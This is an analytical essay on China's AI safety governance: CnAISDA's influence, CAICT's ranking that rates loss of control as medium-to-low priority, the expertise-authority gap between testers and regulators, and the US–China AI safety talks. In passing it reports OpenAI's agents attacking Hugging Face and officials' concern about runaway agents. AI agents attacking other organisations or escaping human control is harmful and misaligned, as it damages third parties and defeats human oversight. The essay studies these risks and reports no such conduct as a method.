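Experts can contribute to a conference without their warnings reaching the leaders, as happened at the World Internet Conference in November 2025. About 40 experts, led by Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, warned in a report of risks to "even human survival". According to Concordia AI, the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions hardly mentioned AI and left out AI safety altogether. The report may still have influenced the CAC, which was warning about loss of control and biological risks by September 2026. But Mythos and the attack on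 Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents came in between, and either could have prompted the CAC's warnings instead.

CnAISDA's members don't all agree on how urgent loss of control is. In the same month, CAICT, a member, rated it a medium-to-low priority. The table shows the full ranking from a 58-page report.

| Priority | CAICT's reasoning or example |
|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already visible in current systems |
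| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in some industries: likely, but less severe |
| Medium to low | Self-aware AI and loss of control: very severe, but unlikely soon and technologically immature |
| Low | Uses still at the trial stage, or threats of limited scope |

CAICT advises the industry ministry and helps write standards, so officials are more likely to read its ranking of risks than a declaration by scientists. A ministry that followed the ranking would prioritize information leaks from chatbots over loss of human control of AI.

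The ranking marks loss of control down twice for much the same reason, because it counts the technology's maturity separately from the likelihood of harm. An immature technology probably can't cause the harm yet, which is already a reason to call the harm unlikely. The ranking also favours waiting, although waiting is most dangerous for the severest risks if their estimated likelihood is too low. CAICT's advice to keep monitoring the danger only partly addresses this problem.

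The ranking's estimate of the likelihood of loss of control was soon out of date. Ten months later, TC260 was treating loss of control as a present risk, and CAICT had added it to its benchmark. The ranking is good evidence that safety advocates had not persuaded CAICT, one of their own members, by November 2025, but weaker evidence of what CAICT thinks now.

Even an institute with skilled testers can lose influence quickly, as the American one did in 2026. The White House pushed out the institute's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out a new presidential order. The Asia Society still considers it to have the most testing expertise in the US government. CnAISDA has no published budget to cut or known director to dismiss, but it also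 depends on officials who could lose interest.

### CnAISDA, WAICO, the CAC and TC260

In September 2025 Geopolitechs argued that CnAISDA was about to lose its purpose. The CAC would keep control of AI rules within China and use TC260's annual frameworks to guide companies without passing new laws. The organisation that became WAICO would represent China and its partners abroad, including at the UN.

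The argument about domestic policy has held up well. Since then, the CAC and other agencies have issued guidelines for AI agents, and TC260 has published a third framework. CnAISDA's members contribute to such work as laboratories and research institutes with seats on committees, and they don't need to act in the network's name to take part.

The prediction about WAICO looks weaker, because an organisation of governments can't easily act as China's counterpart to another country's institute. Graylin and colleagues describe WAICO's work as mainly infrastructure and training for developing countries. A British scientist who wants to compare tests for deception would still look for a Chinese laboratory, and CnAISDA can introduce them to one. In July 2026, CnAISDA still described itself as "representing China" in exchanges with foreign institutes, according to the Institute for AI International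 Governance at Tsinghua University.

The CAC may be the more serious rival for influence abroad. It runs the World Internet Conference, and at WAIC in 2026 it released its own initiative on the global governance of AI agents, as Johanna Costigan noted in DigiChina's forum. If the CAC were willing to talk, foreign governments that want to know what Chinese developers will have to do would learn more from it than from a network of scientists.

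At the 2025 conference, CnAISDA ran a three-hour public plenary. In 2026 it ran a closed-door evening meeting for about 70 people. This could be a demotion, but it could also be a sensible choice, because testers will say more about weaknesses in critical infrastructure in private. Meeting foreign delegates suits CnAISDA, whose main task is to talk to foreigners, but does little for its influence over Chinese ministries.

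WAICO could still displace CnAISDA if it starts writing common tests or collecting reports of AI accidents. Several Chinese contacts told Graylin, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. WAICO would be an obvious place for Beijing to try the idea. CnAISDA's members would probably do the technical work either way, but under WAICO their results would go to governments, which have more power to act on them than a network of institutes does.

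### Why testers lack authority and regulators lack testers

The Asia Society analysts call the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". The people who know most about testing frontier models have no power to give orders, and too few people who understand the tests work at the agencies that have that power.

A good tester needs to know how developers train a model, how its behaviour changes with different settings, and how a developer could inflate its score by training on the test questions. People mostly learn this by building large models, so good testers work in laboratories and universities. The authority of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) grew out of controlling online content, which calls for different skills.

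If the testers had legal powers, Alibaba or DeepSeek might have to show unreleased work to a competitor, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A new independent agency would avoid this conflict of interest, but it would take responsibilities away from the CAC, the industry ministry and the police, which all have reasons to object. The Asia Society adds that the division of responsibility in China is partly deliberate.

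The gap is narrower for hacking than for other dangers. The CAC works with the national computer emergency response centre, whose staff deal with cyberattacks. No similar partnership is visible for biology, where a tester may need secret information about weapons to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. In the United States, the nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Chinese technical institutes don't appear to have comparable arrangements with the security services.

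China could close much of the gap without creating an agency. The CAC could keep the power to accept or reject a filing, name a few laboratories whose results it will rely on, and bar any laboratory from testing a direct competitor. The laboratories would gain influence at once, because a bad result would delay a launch. Developers would also lobby more over the results, which they have little reason to do when nobody uses them.

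### Who advises China in the talks with Washington

Vice Premier He Lifeng leads the Chinese side in AI safety talks with the United States, and the September 2026 talks took place under the trade consultations he runs. He is responsible for finance and trade, and the commerce ministry that supports him has no known team for testing frontier models. The accounts of the September talks in Global Times and the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報 (*貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*) don't name a technical adviser on the Chinese side.

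The foreign ministry's advisers are easier to identify. The ministry has its own coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). But according to the Asia Society, it relies heavily on outsiders, above all Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue is the institute's dean and Fu its honorary dean. Neither they nor the other leading safety experts have formal authority to negotiate.

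Moving the talks into the trade channel may have weakened the Tsinghua experts, whose closest ties are with the diplomats. They may still be able to reach the talks through the NDRC, where Huo works and people close to He remain influential, but that connection is speculative. Zeng's appearance in a Chinese delegation would be a clearer sign of their influence, and the Asia Society analysts said they would watch for it.

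Tsinghua's experts also talk to Americans unofficially. Da Wei of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and Colin Kahl, a former senior US defence official, led the 13th round of one such dialogue in Dubai in November 2025. More than 30 participants worked through scenarios, discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, and compared what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua University's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

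Some of this later came up in the official talks. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of the same centre, proposed a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, as *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reported. The governments agreed to create one in September. After meeting He that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted a shared understanding of the main dangers, including runaway agents (translated with the word 失控 in the Chinese report).

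It is unclear whether the unofficial talks led to either result. American officials were already discussing an emergency channel around the time Xiao made her proposal, and Bessent was speaking two months after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The experts' work probably made the official talks easier, because officials who use the same terms waste less time on misunderstandings. But there is no good evidence that the governments would have failed to agree on a channel without it.

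The experts could have more influence when the two sides discuss how to test models, a topic Bessent put on the agenda for Shenzhen. A trade negotiator can promise to set up a hotline without knowing how a model works, but to judge an American testing method or offer a Chinese one, China's negotiator would need advice from people who have run such tests. Most of the Chinese institutions that have run them and published the results belong to CnAISDA.
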